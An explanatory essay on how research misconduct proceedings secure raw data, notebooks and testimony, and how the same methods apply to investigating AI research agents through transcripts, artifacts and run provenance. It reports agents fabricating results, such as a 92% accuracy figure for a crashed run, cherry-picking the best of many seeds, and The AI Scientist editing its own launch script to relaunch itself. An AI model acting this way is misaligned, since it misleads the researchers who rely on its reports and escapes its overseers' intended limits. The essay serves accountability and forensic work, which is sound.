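# Raw data, lab notebooks and interviews in research misconduct inquiries, and their counterparts for AI research agents

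## What a misconduct inquiry has to establish

Research misconduct is the fabrication, falsification or plagiarism of research. When someone accuses a scientist of it, the scientist's institution secures the original records of the work, compares them with what the scientist published, and questions the scientist and others on the project. Federal rules set the main steps of this process for much US government-funded research. Under those rules, the whole process is a "research misconduct proceeding" and the accused is the "respondent". People commonly call the whole process an "inquiry", but formally that is only the middle stage.

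Since 2024, AI systems built on language models have also carried out whole studies. These research agents come up with the idea, plan and run the experiments, and write the paper with little or no human help. Their papers can contain false results too. When one does, a laboratory, journal or funder has to find out what happened in the experiment and how the report came to differ from it, as institutions have done for decades with human researchers.

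### Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the rules for health research in Part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR Part 93), which it last rewrote in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The rules define fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data, in a way that makes the research record misrepresent the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. It does not include reusing one's own text or disputes over authorship.

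A researcher who enters weights for mice that nobody weighed has fabricated data. Dropping the three heaviest mice without disclosing it, so that a diet drug seems to work, is falsification, even though every remaining number is genuine. An investigator can often establish plagiarism by comparing two texts. Fabrication and falsification misrepresent what happened in the laboratory, so the investigator needs evidence of what happened that is independent of the report.

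The new text applies to allegations that an institution receives on or after 1 January 2026. Older allegations stay under the 2005 version unless the institution and the respondent both opt for the new one in writing. According to the Office of Research Integrity (2026), the HHS office that oversees these cases, the rule now applies to all institutions, meaning those that seek or receive money for biomedical or behavioural research from the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. A private AI company that studies machine learning with its own funds would normally fall outside the rule, but it may still borrow the procedure. Part 93 leaves institutions free to handle cases it does not cover as they see fit.

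### Assessment, inquiry, investigation

A proceeding begins with an allegation and a short assessment. The institution's research integrity officer, or another designated official, checks whether the allegation falls within the definition of misconduct, whether Part 93 covers the research, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough that evidence might be found. The official looks only at readily accessible information. If the allegation meets all three criteria, the institution must promptly take custody of the research records and open an inquiry.

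The inquiry is a first review of the evidence to decide whether a full investigation should follow. The institution must try in good faith to notify the respondent in writing before or when the inquiry starts. It has 90 days to finish the inquiry, or longer if circumstances require, and may choose to interview people. To proceed to an investigation, it needs a reasonable basis for concluding that the allegation fits the definition of misconduct, and some indication from the early fact-finding that the allegation may have substance. The inquiry cannot make a finding of misconduct or settle whether the respondent acted deliberately.

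Only the investigation can do that. It must start within 30 days of the decision to hold one and finish within 180 days, unless the Office of Research Integrity grants an extension. Investigators with the right scientific expertise and no unresolved conflicts of interest examine all the relevant records, interview the respondent and witnesses, and follow up every significant lead, including signs of further misconduct. The respondent receives the draft report and has 30 days to comment. If the investigators recommend a finding of misconduct, their final report must state, for each allegation, who committed the misconduct, what kind it was, and the person's state of mind. A senior official who is not the research integrity officer then decides. The file goes to the Office of Research Integrity, which can make its own finding, and HHS can take measures ranging from correcting the record to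 terminating a grant.

### The three things to prove

For a finding of misconduct, HHS requires that the conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, that the respondent acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the allegation is proved by a preponderance of the evidence. Under this standard, which is the usual one in US civil cases, a fact must be more likely true than not when the evidence for and against it is weighed, but it need not be proved beyond a reasonable doubt.

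The mental element is usually the hard part. HHS left the three terms undefined in 2005 and defined them in 2024:

- To act intentionally is to act "with the aim of carrying out the act".
- To act knowingly is to act "with awareness of the act".
- To act recklessly is to propose, perform or review research, or report its results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

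None of the three degrees of intent requires an aim to deceive. Someone who means to change a value and does so has acted intentionally, whatever the motive. The same three degrees apply outside health research, since the National Science Foundation (NSF) includes them in its own regulation. NSF (2021) describes them to investigation committees as a continuum.

Recklessness gave institutions the most trouble of the three. In a survey published by COGR (2025), an association of research institutions, more than half of those who answered wanted clarification of six of the eleven newly defined terms. "Recklessly" and "accepted practices of the relevant research community" were among the three they cited most. The government's Office of Research Integrity clarified "recklessly" in *State of Mind* (2026). A committee must show that the respondent knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or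 plagiarism in the particular circumstances and was indifferent to it. Sloppy practice does not prove this, nor does the belief that a careful scientist would have checked. A committee may find that a respondent acted both knowingly and intentionally, but it cannot combine either finding with recklessness.

The burden of proof lies with the institution, or with HHS where HHS makes the finding. Respondents must prove any affirmative defence they raise (a defence that introduces new facts), and in some circumstances destroying or withholding records counts as evidence against them. Honest error is not misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) advises that an institution need not disprove an error that nothing points to, but must weigh any evidence of one, whoever supplies it. If the institution concludes that the respondent made an honest mistake, it may close the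 case at the inquiry stage or later, and need not consider state of mind further.

### Why the paper cannot settle it

Outsiders can find signs of fraud in a paper's posted data, but they need the original records to confirm how the data were altered. The psychologist Joe Simmons and his fellow bloggers at Data Colada had alerted Harvard to what they considered evidence of fraud in four studies that the Harvard professor Francesca Gino co-authored. In one of these, 599 people wrote about their hopes, their duties or a neutral topic. The bloggers had worked out from the posted data file how somebody might have altered it. Harvard then hired a forensic firm, which compared the posted file with the original in Gino's account at the survey service Qualtrics. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) reports that the comparison confirmed the bloggers' deduction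 and showed exactly which changes had produced the published result. Repeating the analysis on the posted file would not have exposed the problem, because the published result was based on that file.

The original file can show that values changed between collection and publication, but not necessarily who changed them or with what intent. Gino, who was suing the bloggers for defamation, had an explanation for the alterations, but Simmons called it extremely implausible. A committee has to look beyond the data to choose between such accounts.

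To assess state of mind, the Office of Research Integrity points committees to emails from the time, hard drives and file metadata, successive versions of a manuscript or figure, and interviews and written replies. Some patterns count towards intent, such as falsifications that all support the hypothesis or a change that appeared just after a referee asked for a stronger result. To assess whether the respondent made an honest mistake, the office suggests asking whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether it happened once or many times, and whether the respondent took reasonable steps to correct it. It also lists readily admitting the mistake without trying to explain how it happened as behaviour to consider. Applying any of these tests requires either a record from before the accusation or a person to question, and most work better with both, because the questioner can check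 the answers against the record.

### What a research agent is, and what it leaves behind

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, is a convenient example because its makers have described it at length since 2024. It does machine learning research, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) lists its steps in order: idea, literature search, experiment, analysis, manuscript and review.

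A run starts when a person supplies a topic or a template, some computing power and a prompt, the written instruction that sets the task. The language model can only produce text, so ordinary software does the rest. The model proposes ideas and search terms, and the software fetches papers. The model then writes code for an experiment, which the software runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. The software returns whatever the code printed, including error messages, and the model uses this to revise the code and try again, perhaps many times. Once it has results, the model writes code to plot them, drafts the paper and passes the draft to another model for review. One paper produced this way scored above the average human acceptance threshold at a workshop, which has a lower bar than a main conference.

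No person has to look at an experiment's output at any point in this sequence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares such systems by what people supplied and how the results were checked. A model and the workshop's reviewers checked The AI Scientist's results. AI reviewers checked the results of ScientistTwo, a 2026 system that takes its problems from published papers and simulates the rebuttal to its reviewers, and people scored a subset. In the paper's own project, agents produced problems, proofs, code and drafts across several theoretical fields, fresh agents reviewed them, and human review was incomplete. A wrong number can therefore pass from a failed run into a finished paper before any person has seen the run or the paper.

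An investigator will find four kinds of records from the run. The transcript is the step-by-step log of the agent's messages, its commands and the outputs it received. It may include or be accompanied by a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Artifacts are the code, configuration files, logs and result files that the experiments leave on disk. They can be very informative. In one run, The AI Scientist edited its own script so that the script would relaunch itself, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) could still reproduce the altered code two years after the system's debut. Self-report is anything the agent states about its own work, from the paper's methods section to its replies to later questions.

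These line up roughly with the evidence in a human case.

| Human case | Nearest agent counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Artifacts, above all result files and logs | The agent wrote the code behind the files and can often edit the files as well |
| Laboratory notebook | Transcript, with any chain of thought | Software normally keeps the log, so the agent does not choose what to enter |
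| The accused's testimony | Self-report, above all answers under questioning | A model questioned later may know of the run only what its questioner shows it |
| Colleagues' testimony | Transcripts and answers of other agents on the project | The "colleagues" may be copies of the same model |

HHS defines a respondent as an individual, and its rule has no provision for charging software, so in a formal proceeding the respondent is a person who used the agent or put their name to its paper. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) issued guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. According to ORI's summary, the test is still whether the research falls within accepted practice, however the researcher used AI, and an AI detector's output cannot prove misconduct on its own. The consultancy Ankura notes in *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* that a citation invented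 by a model may not count as fabrication, because that term covers only data or results, unless the references are themselves the data, as they can be in a literature review.

Whether a person is found responsible for an agent's fabrication will depend largely on whether they were reckless. Suppose an agent reports an accuracy of 92% for an experiment that crashed, and a researcher submits the paper without reading it. If the researcher had seen the same agent invent a figure the month before, a committee can establish that they knew of the risk and ask whether they were indifferent to it. A researcher who did not know that agents invent figures was careless, and on the government's reading carelessness is not enough for a finding of misconduct. Claims of ignorance will become harder to believe as evidence that agents fabricate results becomes widely known.

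The agent's own conduct is still a question of fact, and it matters to anyone who relies on the agent's other papers. A misconduct committee can use a complete transcript to check whether the crash appeared in the text the model had received by the time it wrote "92%". The committee cannot resolve whether a language model has a state of mind in the legal sense, and it does not need to.

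## Securing the original records and asking for raw data

Once an allegation is credible enough for an inquiry, the institution has to secure the original records before anyone can alter or lose them. In this step, which research integrity officers call sequestration, the institution takes custody of the records or exact copies, lists what it has taken and stores it securely. Journal editors and other scientists can only ask for the data, and several studies have counted how often they get it.

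### How an institution takes the records

Under the HHS rule, the institution must, whenever possible, obtain the records before or at the same time as it notifies the respondent, because a respondent who learns of the allegation first could alter or destroy them. The duty continues throughout the case. If a witness mentions a second notebook in the third month, for example, the institution must obtain that too.

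ORI's *Research Records* (2025), a nonbinding guide to the new rule, lists what institutions may need to take: forensic copies of hard drives, laboratory notebooks showing how and in what order samples were prepared, instruments' proprietary files, and graphing software with its files. It also lists orders to core facilities (shared services that laboratories send samples to) and the results returned. These are particularly useful because someone other than the respondent has a copy.

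The guide defines raw data as a researcher's primary observations, before any processing or modification. ORI wants the original files, not screenshots, along with their metadata, the information stored with a file about how and when it was made. For example, a microscope's image file may record the time and settings, which are usually lost when the picture is pasted into a slide. An outside reviewer should be able to trace a questioned figure back to its source data and see how the researcher produced the figure from them. For laboratory and clinical studies, ORI asks for an audit trail covering the whole study, which may have to include related manuscripts that a journal or funder is still considering.

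According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2024), the 2005 rules allowed copies in place of originals only for instruments with several users, while the 2024 rules accept copies of any evidence if they are "substantially equivalent in evidentiary value". Copied files should therefore keep their folder structure and metadata, according to ORI. Dragging a folder onto a USB stick can reset the dates on every file in it, and the case may depend on those dates.

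Where appropriate, the institution must give the respondent copies of the records or reasonable supervised access to them. It must do the same for the evidence behind the draft investigation report. Respondents need this material to defend themselves, and a laboratory with a working copy can continue its research.

From the moment it sequesters an item, the institution should document who is responsible for it and where it is. This chain of custody protects both sides. Without it, a respondent can argue that somebody altered a file after the institution took it, and the committee has no good reply. COGR's *Research Integrity* page has offered templates for custody logs, receipts and inventories since September 2025.

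The institution must then keep everything, including physical objects and material the committee never used, for seven years after the proceeding ends, or after any related HHS proceeding if that ends later. Institutions complained about the burden of holding irrelevant records, but ORI kept the requirement because it had found that records first set aside could later prove relevant. The inventory need only describe unused material in general terms, but ORI can still ask to see it under its *Institutional Record Best Practices Guidance* (2026). HHS expected its reporting and record-keeping requirements to take about 961 hours per case, roughly a third of them for taking and keeping records and opening the inquiry.

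### When missing records count against the respondent

Sometimes there are no original records to secure. The respondent may have destroyed them, may never have kept any, or may be the only person who knows that the experiment did not happen. Under the HHS rule, missing records count as evidence of misconduct only in certain situations, and HHS narrowed those situations considerably in 2024.

| What the respondent did | 2005 rule | 2024 rule |
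|---|---|---|
| Intentionally or knowingly destroyed records after learning of the allegation | Evidence of misconduct, if a significant departure from accepted practice | Evidence of misconduct |
| Destroyed records before learning of the allegation | Could be evidence, on the same condition | Not mentioned |
| Had the chance to keep adequate records and did not | Could be evidence, on the same condition | Not mentioned |
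| Kept records but produced them late | Could be evidence, on the same condition | Not mentioned |
| Claims to have the records but refuses to hand them over | Could be evidence, on the same condition | Evidence of misconduct |

Under the old text, an institution could use poor record-keeping as part of its case if it showed that the respondent had acted at least recklessly and had departed significantly from what other researchers in the field do. The new text drops recklessness and does not mention records that never existed. It still covers a postdoc who wipes a laptop the evening after receiving the letter, or a professor who insists that the gel images are at home and refuses to bring them in. This provision does not cover a student who scribbled results on paper towels and threw them away.

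In the explanation published with the rule, HHS stated that an institution may still draw an adverse inference from facts outside these two situations "if appropriate". For example, if a scientist deletes one folder out of two hundred a week before a colleague files a complaint that everybody in the laboratory knew was coming, a committee can reasonably draw such an inference. It would have to explain the inference in its report, because it could not simply cite the rule.

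Even where the provision applies, a missing record is only evidence, and the institution still has to prove the allegation. A wiped laptop may suggest that the respondent had something to hide, but it cannot show which measurements were invented.

The new wording makes the timing of sequestration more important. Destroying records automatically counts against the respondent only if it happened after they knew of the allegation, and by then the institution should already have the records.

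### What happens when people ask for the data

*No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) covers 180 manuscripts that Tsuyoshi Miyakawa handled as editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain* between 2017 and September 2019. In 41 cases the results looked "too beautiful to be true", with very short error bars on few samples, for example, or a huge effect, so Miyakawa asked for the raw data before sending the manuscript to reviewers. The authors withdrew 21 of these manuscripts without providing any data. They resubmitted the other 20, and Miyakawa rejected 19 of them because the data were insufficient. In nine the data were partial or absent, and in seven they did not match the results in the paper. Miyakawa sent the remaining manuscript to review, and the journal published it.

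The finding that more than 97% failed to produce adequate data applies only to manuscripts that an experienced editor already distrusted, so it can't be extended to the other 139. The request also included exact p-values and corrections for multiple testing, so some authors may have withdrawn because of the extra statistics, although Miyakawa doubts that this was the main reason. Miyakawa also estimates that more than a quarter of all 180 manuscripts might contain fabricated data, but this estimate deserves little weight because it is based on researchers' guesses in two informal Twitter polls.

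Fourteen of the 40 failed manuscripts later appeared in other journals, 12 of them in journals whose policies required or recommended sharing data with readers on request. Miyakawa wrote to the 12 teams and asked each for the data behind one figure. Ten never replied. One sent data for a single sample per condition, although its paper had six, and one declined because the data contained other novel information.

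John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised controlled trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. The journal obtained individual patient data for 153 of them, in spreadsheets with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports false data in 67 of these 153 trials (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without spreadsheets (2%). Carlisle judged 40 of the trials with spreadsheets and 3 of the others so badly flawed that a journal would have retracted them, and called these "zombie" trials.

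The comparison could partly reflect suspicion, since editors may ask for spreadsheets when they already doubt a trial. But Carlisle's counts show that false data were almost as common when the journal asked routinely. Until March 2019 it asked selectively, and 8 of the 16 spreadsheets it obtained (50%) contained false data. From then on it asked routinely for spreadsheets for trials from the countries that submitted most, and 59 of the 137 spreadsheets from this period (43%) contained false data. Trials from those countries are not a random sample of the world's trials, so the 43% figure cannot be applied to medicine in general.

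The spreadsheets helped because they contained far more numbers than the papers did. A typical paper gave averages for five characteristics of the patients at the start of the trial, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. In one trial that the journal had already published, Carlisle found blocks of copied values only after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight. In another, he didn't notice until the paper's fourth revision that sequences of numbers were repeated down the columns for one group. The authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. The usual statistical screen for suspicious averages in a published paper would have caught few of these cases, since 61 of the 73 trials with false data passed it.

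However, Carlisle used "false" broadly, to cover impossible values and wrong calculations as well as copied rows, whether or not the authors knew about them. The journal published two of the trials after helping the authors correct what seemed to be honest and fairly minor mistakes. Carlisle made all the judgements alone, knew which country each trial came from, and admits he found some problems only on a second or third look. The 44% is therefore the rate at which one reader detected data he considered false, and the rate of fraud could be a good deal lower.

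Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, studied 209 of these trials submitted after the change of policy and found that all 35 of those bad enough to retract had individual patient data available. Nothing else they examined, such as sample size, registration or the distribution of p-values, reliably separated the 35 from the rest. Some of the trials without individual patient data may well have been just as bad, but nobody could tell.

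Outside the review process, data are much harder to get. Many papers carry a statement that the authors will share their data on request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested this on articles published in January 2019 in 333 open-access journals from BioMed Central. They wrote to 1,792 corresponding authors who had said they were willing to share. Of these, 254 (14%) replied, and about 7% provided usable data. The other 1,670 (93%) declined or did not answer.

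Authors share data more readily when they want something from the person asking. Between June 2023 and February 2024, *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for trials that it was sending to peer review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) found that authors supplied the data for 59 of 68 trials (87%). They probably did so because they still needed the journal's approval, whereas Gabelica's authors had already published. For six trials, the request alone prompted authors to report errors that they wanted to correct in their manuscript. Authors supplied full statistical code for only 24 of the 68 trials, even though code raises fewer privacy concerns than patient records. Several sent documents labelled as code that contained none, which suggests that they lacked the technical skill to provide it.

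### Innocent reasons for refusing

An unanswered email from a stranger asking for data is weak evidence of misconduct. The author may have changed jobs, or may not want to spend two days finding and labelling files for someone else. Miyakawa accepts that some authors who withdrew may have gone to a journal that asked for less, or may have wanted to keep their data for further papers, though photographs of gels offer little material for a second paper. Large files such as video of animal behaviour are also expensive to store and share, and Miyakawa's own database of mouse behaviour holds only the numbers extracted from the footage.

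Privacy is the most respectable reason for withholding raw data, and in a clinical trial it may be a legal one. Of the nine groups that gave Bramley no patient data, one cited ethical concerns and another would provide the data only if the journal accepted the paper. In a misconduct proceeding, privacy requires careful handling of the data but seldom justifies withholding it. The institution must keep confidential any records that could identify research subjects, and may disclose them only to those who need them for the case. ORI advises institutions to consult their lawyers before sequestering clinical records.

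When a respondent says the files are lost, an investigator can look for other records that a real experiment would leave, such as antibody orders, microscope bookings or payments to a core facility. If those records exist and match the dates in the paper, the loss is easier to believe. If a supposed study of 400 patients left no consent forms, invoices or emails, the investigator has reason to doubt that it took place.

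### What to secure from a research agent

Some of the usual excuses for missing records are less convincing for a research agent, because software can log every command automatically and copying the log takes minutes. Other innocent explanations are more common, because much of an agent's work takes place on rented computers that are automatically erased. An investigator should aim to obtain the following.

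| Record | What it allows an investigator to do | Who usually holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, including the exact text sent to the model at each step | Establish what the model had received before it wrote a disputed number | The laboratory or the supplier of the agent software | Automatic deletion; condensing of long sessions |
| Chain of thought | Look for a stated reason for dropping or changing a result | The model's provider; the laboratory may have only a summary | The provider never releases it, or deletes it |
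| Code at each version | Match a result to the script that produced it | The laboratory's code repository or the sandbox | The agent overwrites the file |
| All result files, including those from failed and abandoned runs | Find crashes and results that the paper leaves out | The sandbox or cloud storage | Deletion of the sandbox; the agent's own tidying |
| Prompts, from people and from the surrounding software | See whether a person asked for a particular outcome | The laboratory and the software supplier | Someone edits the template without saving the old one |
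| Exact model version and its settings | Identify the system that did the work and run it again | The provider; the laboratory's configuration files | An update under the same name; retirement of the model |
| Random seeds | Repeat an experiment with the same random choices | The code or the run's logs | Nobody records them |
| Computing environment: software versions, hardware and input data | Tell a software fault from an invented result | The sandbox or its saved image | A rebuild with newer software |

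An investigator needs the text sent to the model as well as the transcript shown on the user's screen, because the two may differ. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long project the agent software may send it a summary of earlier steps instead of the steps themselves. Suppose a training run crashes on the first day, the summary omits the crash, and on the third day the agent writes that the run reached 92% accuracy. The full session log contains the error message, but the text sent to the model on the third day does not. An investigator with only the log might wrongly conclude that the model had the error message in its input when it wrote the figure. If several agents worked on the project, the investigator needs these records for each of them.

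Abandoned runs matter because leaving out results can be falsification. An agent can train a model twenty times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a program) and report the best score as though it were typical. Every file behind the published score would be genuine, and only the records of the other nineteen runs would show the problem. An agent, or a student tidying up, is most likely to delete those records.

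Each version of the code needs saving for a similar reason. An agent may run a script, alter it and run it again within a few minutes, so the final script may not be the one that produced the published figure. An agent may also change parts of the system that its makers expected to stay fixed, as The AI Scientist did when it edited its own launch script. Result files without code are weaker evidence than a clinical spreadsheet. Carlisle caught people who copied and pasted rows, but a few lines of code can produce thousands of plausible random values with no repeated blocks, and the investigator then has to find the lines that made them.

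A committee will want to see the prompts before it decides who was responsible for a false table, because the researcher may have instructed the agent to "make sure the new method wins". The standing instructions built into the agent software matter too, and the researcher may never have read them. Strange results sometimes come from a software library that changed between versions, and the seeds and environment records help the committee check for this. A respondent who blames such a fault is entitled to that check.

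### Which records disappear first

The agent's sandbox is usually the first record to be lost. It is often a temporary container, which the host may delete as soon as the task ends, along with any files nobody copied out. The laboratory may keep the paper, the figures and the final code but lose the failed runs within minutes. If a disputed project is still running, the institution should have a technician pause the agent and save an image of the whole container before anyone shuts it down. The institution should not ask the agent to collect its own files, because the agent would add to the evidence and might change it.

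The laboratory may never have had the agent's hidden reasoning. Some providers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it, and keep the full text on their own systems, if they keep it at all. A summary does not meet the test of equivalent evidentiary value because it is a separate text about the original. The institution should write to the provider at once with the account, dates and session identifiers, and ask it to suspend deletion.

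Transcripts usually last longer, but how long depends on the contract, the account settings and how the logging was set up. An export with timestamps, session identifiers and tool outputs is equivalent to a raw instrument file, while a PDF of the conversation is closer to the screenshot that ORI considers inadequate. The technician should also compute a checksum (a short code derived from a file's contents) for each copy, so that anyone can later confirm that it has not changed.

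Models tend to be the last evidence to disappear, but the loss can be permanent for everyone outside the company. A provider may retire a version after newer ones replace it, or let a general product name point to a different version from one month to the next. The name in the laboratory's records may then no longer identify the model that was used. If an inquiry is likely to need the model again, it should ask for the retirement date early and arrange any tests before then. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the institution can keep its own copy.

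The records of a single project may therefore sit with a university, a cloud host, an agent software supplier and a model provider. When several research institutions are involved, HHS expects one to lead any joint proceeding and to obtain records from the others. It is less clear how this applies to commercial suppliers. An institution must take reasonable steps to make its members cooperate, and its members can include the employees of contractors. A university might argue that this covers its model provider. In practice, it will probably get only what its contract entitles it to, so it should negotiate access to logs before buying the service.

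The rule on missing records is also hard to apply to automatic deletion. Suppose a researcher receives notice of an allegation on Monday, and on Friday a scheduled job erases the agent's logs. If the researcher set up the job on Tuesday, that looks like knowing destruction. If the job had run every Friday for two years and the researcher forgot about it, the rule's wording hardly fits, because forgetting about a job is different from destroying the logs. If the researcher remembered the job and let it run, the rule's application is open to argument. An institution can avoid much of this argument by suspending the job before it sends the notice and by mentioning scheduled deletions in its written instructions to the respondent.

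The seven-year retention period does not protect records deleted before the institution took custody. A laboratory that wants to defend its agent's results has to save the records as the agent works, on storage where the agent cannot alter or delete them. Code, prompts, settings and transcripts generally take up little space. Large datasets and the saved states of trained models take up much more, so a laboratory might reasonably keep a checksum and instructions for regenerating those files instead. Saving records by default also makes a gap more informative. If a laboratory has complete logs for 300 runs but none for the run behind the disputed table, the committee can ask why that log is missing.

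## Lab notebooks and the provenance of experiment runs

A chain of custody protects a record only after the institution takes it. Before then, the record's reliability depends on how the researcher kept it. Scientists have traditionally used laboratory notebooks to keep a reliable record. When an experiment runs on a computer, software can keep a similar record automatically.

### What makes a notebook good evidence

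A notebook is strong evidence if the scientist wrote each entry at the time of the work, dated it, and kept the entries in order in a bound book with numbered pages. A scientist who writes up an experiment the same day can't tailor the entry to what a referee later asks for. A torn-out sheet leaves a gap in the page numbers, and there is no room between entries to insert an experiment that never took place. If the scientist writes in ink and crosses out mistakes with a single line, the old values stay legible.

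Some laboratories also ask a colleague to sign and date the page. Everything else in the notebook comes from the person whose honesty is in doubt, so a witness who took no part in the experiment is valuable. In US patent disputes over who invented something first, corroboration has similarly had to be independent of the inventor, according to a guide by the law firm Oblon.

These habits don't guarantee that an entry is true, since a forger can write invented measurements into a bound notebook every evening. But forging a record in advance is harder than altering it after an accusation, because the forger has to guess what people will ask.

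### The Schön case: no notebooks and no raw files

Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a remarkable number of apparent breakthroughs in condensed-matter physics and electronic devices. In May 2002, after learning that figures in his papers looked similar, the laboratory's managers appointed a committee of five to investigate. The committee examined 24 allegations (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*).

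The committee asked for raw data for some of the papers and found that the files no longer existed. Schön had deleted virtually all the raw files, reportedly because an old computer lacked memory, and had not systematically kept proper laboratory records. No working devices were left to test, because some had broken during measurement or in transit and Schön had thrown others away. With minor exceptions, he had made the devices, measured them and processed the data alone. Nobody else had witnessed any of the most significant results.

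However, electronic drafts of many papers still contained the processed data behind the figures, so the committee could compare the curves number by number. It found that Schön had reused whole data sets, single curves and parts of curves for different materials or devices, and had used mathematical functions in place of measurements. In one figure on superconductivity in polythiophene, a polymer, identical curves appeared several times. Schön could not explain how they arose, and the committee concluded that they could not be real data. It found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. It considered another six troubling but did not find the evidence compelling, and the remaining two had no clear relationship to publications.

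The committee could find misconduct without Schön's records because the duplication was visible in the figures themselves. Had he invented every curve separately, the committee would have had much less evidence. Without records, it also could not directly confirm or refute the physics. Schön told the committee that some of the swapped data sets could have been honest mistakes. If that was true, a dated entry naming the right file for each figure would have supported him. The committee held the deletion of the raw files against him.

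### The Imanishi-Kari case: a notebook with unreliable dates

The immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari kept plenty of records, but few had reliable dates. In 1986, while at MIT, she and her co-authors reported in the journal *Cell* that inserting a gene into mice changed the antibodies the mice made from their own genes. A postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory then found notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper. Scientists at two universities and a panel at the National Institutes of Health reviewed the work and found errors but no misconduct. But in October 1994, ORI concluded that Imanishi-Kari had deliberately fabricated and falsified data, and the government proposed to bar her from federal grants and contracts for ten years.

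ORI accepted that the disputed data, if genuine, were sufficient to support the paper, so the case depended on whether a single loose-leaf notebook was genuine. A congressional subcommittee had asked document examiners from the US Secret Service to study it. Many of its pages carried paper tapes printed by radiation counters. The examiners compared the colour of the tapes, the printer ink, the pad paper, the ballpoint ink and the impressions that handwriting leaves on the sheet below. They concluded that some pages dated 1984 came from 1986, and that some greenish tapes on pages dated 1985 were probably older.

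Imanishi-Kari appealed, and HHS's Departmental Appeals Board rejected the findings against her after a six-week hearing and a review of more than 70 original notebooks (*Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582*, 1996). MIT News reported that the board's panel cleared her on all 19 counts.

The panel's main objection was that the examiners wrongly assumed Imanishi-Kari had written the notebook in order as she did the experiments. She kept the tapes loose or in folders, seldom dated them, and pasted or copied them onto pages when she was preparing a paper or could no longer stand the mess. The dates she then wrote were estimates, and a page she wrote in 1986 could contain genuine data from 1984. David Baltimore, who led the collaborating laboratory, testified that printouts lay all over her office, some of them yellowing on the window sill, and that she could still find the right one immediately.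 She put the pages into binders only in 1988, on a lawyer's advice, after Congress had subpoenaed the data.

The examiners also had no standard for a normal notebook. They compared hers with 26 from other MIT researchers, and eventually with about 60. Some were bound and numbered, while others were folders of loose paper with dates years apart. The collection was incomplete because departing researchers usually took their notebooks with them, so the lack of green tapes from 1985 in the surviving notebooks did not show that nobody at MIT had used green tape that year.

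The examiners had avoided learning anything about the experiments so that they would stay objective. As a result, they found it suspicious that Imanishi-Kari had cut so many tapes into strips, which she needed to do to line up results from several experiments on one page.

Each test also had limits. Hundreds of thousands of printer ribbons might have contained the same ink. The building manager swapped broken printers several times a year without recording it, and nobody kept a log of who used the counters. Neatly aligned impressions could come from a stack of loose sheets as well as from a pad. The examiners agreed that no single test proved fabrication but argued that the results together did. The panel replied that several insignificant results do not necessarily add up to a significant one.

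The panel ruled only that ORI had not proved its case. It accepted that Imanishi-Kari's record-keeping might deserve criticism and that no hearing could entirely rule out wrongdoing. A logbook beside each counter, recording the date, the user and the printer, might have settled much of the argument about the tapes. The case also shows why investigators should separate what a machine printed from what a person added. In 1989 Imanishi-Kari's lawyer wrote that, strictly speaking, only the counter printouts and X-rays dated from the time of the experiments, and that all the handwriting came later.

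### Describing an agent's run

For an experiment on a computer, the nearest equivalent to a good notebook page is run provenance, a record that links a reported number to the run, code, data and settings that produced it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes a general model for such records called PROV. The model has three main classes:

- An entity is a piece of data, such as a dataset or a results file.
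- An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as a training run.
- An agent is the person or software responsible for an activity.

If a student runs a training script, a PROV record links the run to the dataset it used, the results file it generated and the student. An investigator can start from the results file and follow the links backwards. PROV uses "agent" more broadly than the term "research agent" does, so the student is also an agent.

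The standard has no specific place for prompts or calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover them. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent and records each use of a tool, such as running a program, as an activity. It can link a tool use to the model calls that informed it, and each call to its prompt, its response, and the model's name, provider and settings. In the example of the crashed experiment, these links would let an investigator trace the invented accuracy figure back to the prompt that preceded it.

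Once a programmer marks each tool in the code and routes the model calls through a wrapper, the software automatically saves the inputs and outputs whenever the agent uses a tool or calls the model. Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model helps control a metal 3D printer. The model's choice for one layer feeds into its choice for the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. The recorded links between these choices let an engineer trace the error to its source. The test was preliminary because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not finished.

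If the agent's marked tool is "run this script", the record contains the command but not necessarily what the script did to the files. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that finds these changes by comparing the working folder before and after each command. A user can open any file and see which step, run and model produced it, and what that step read.

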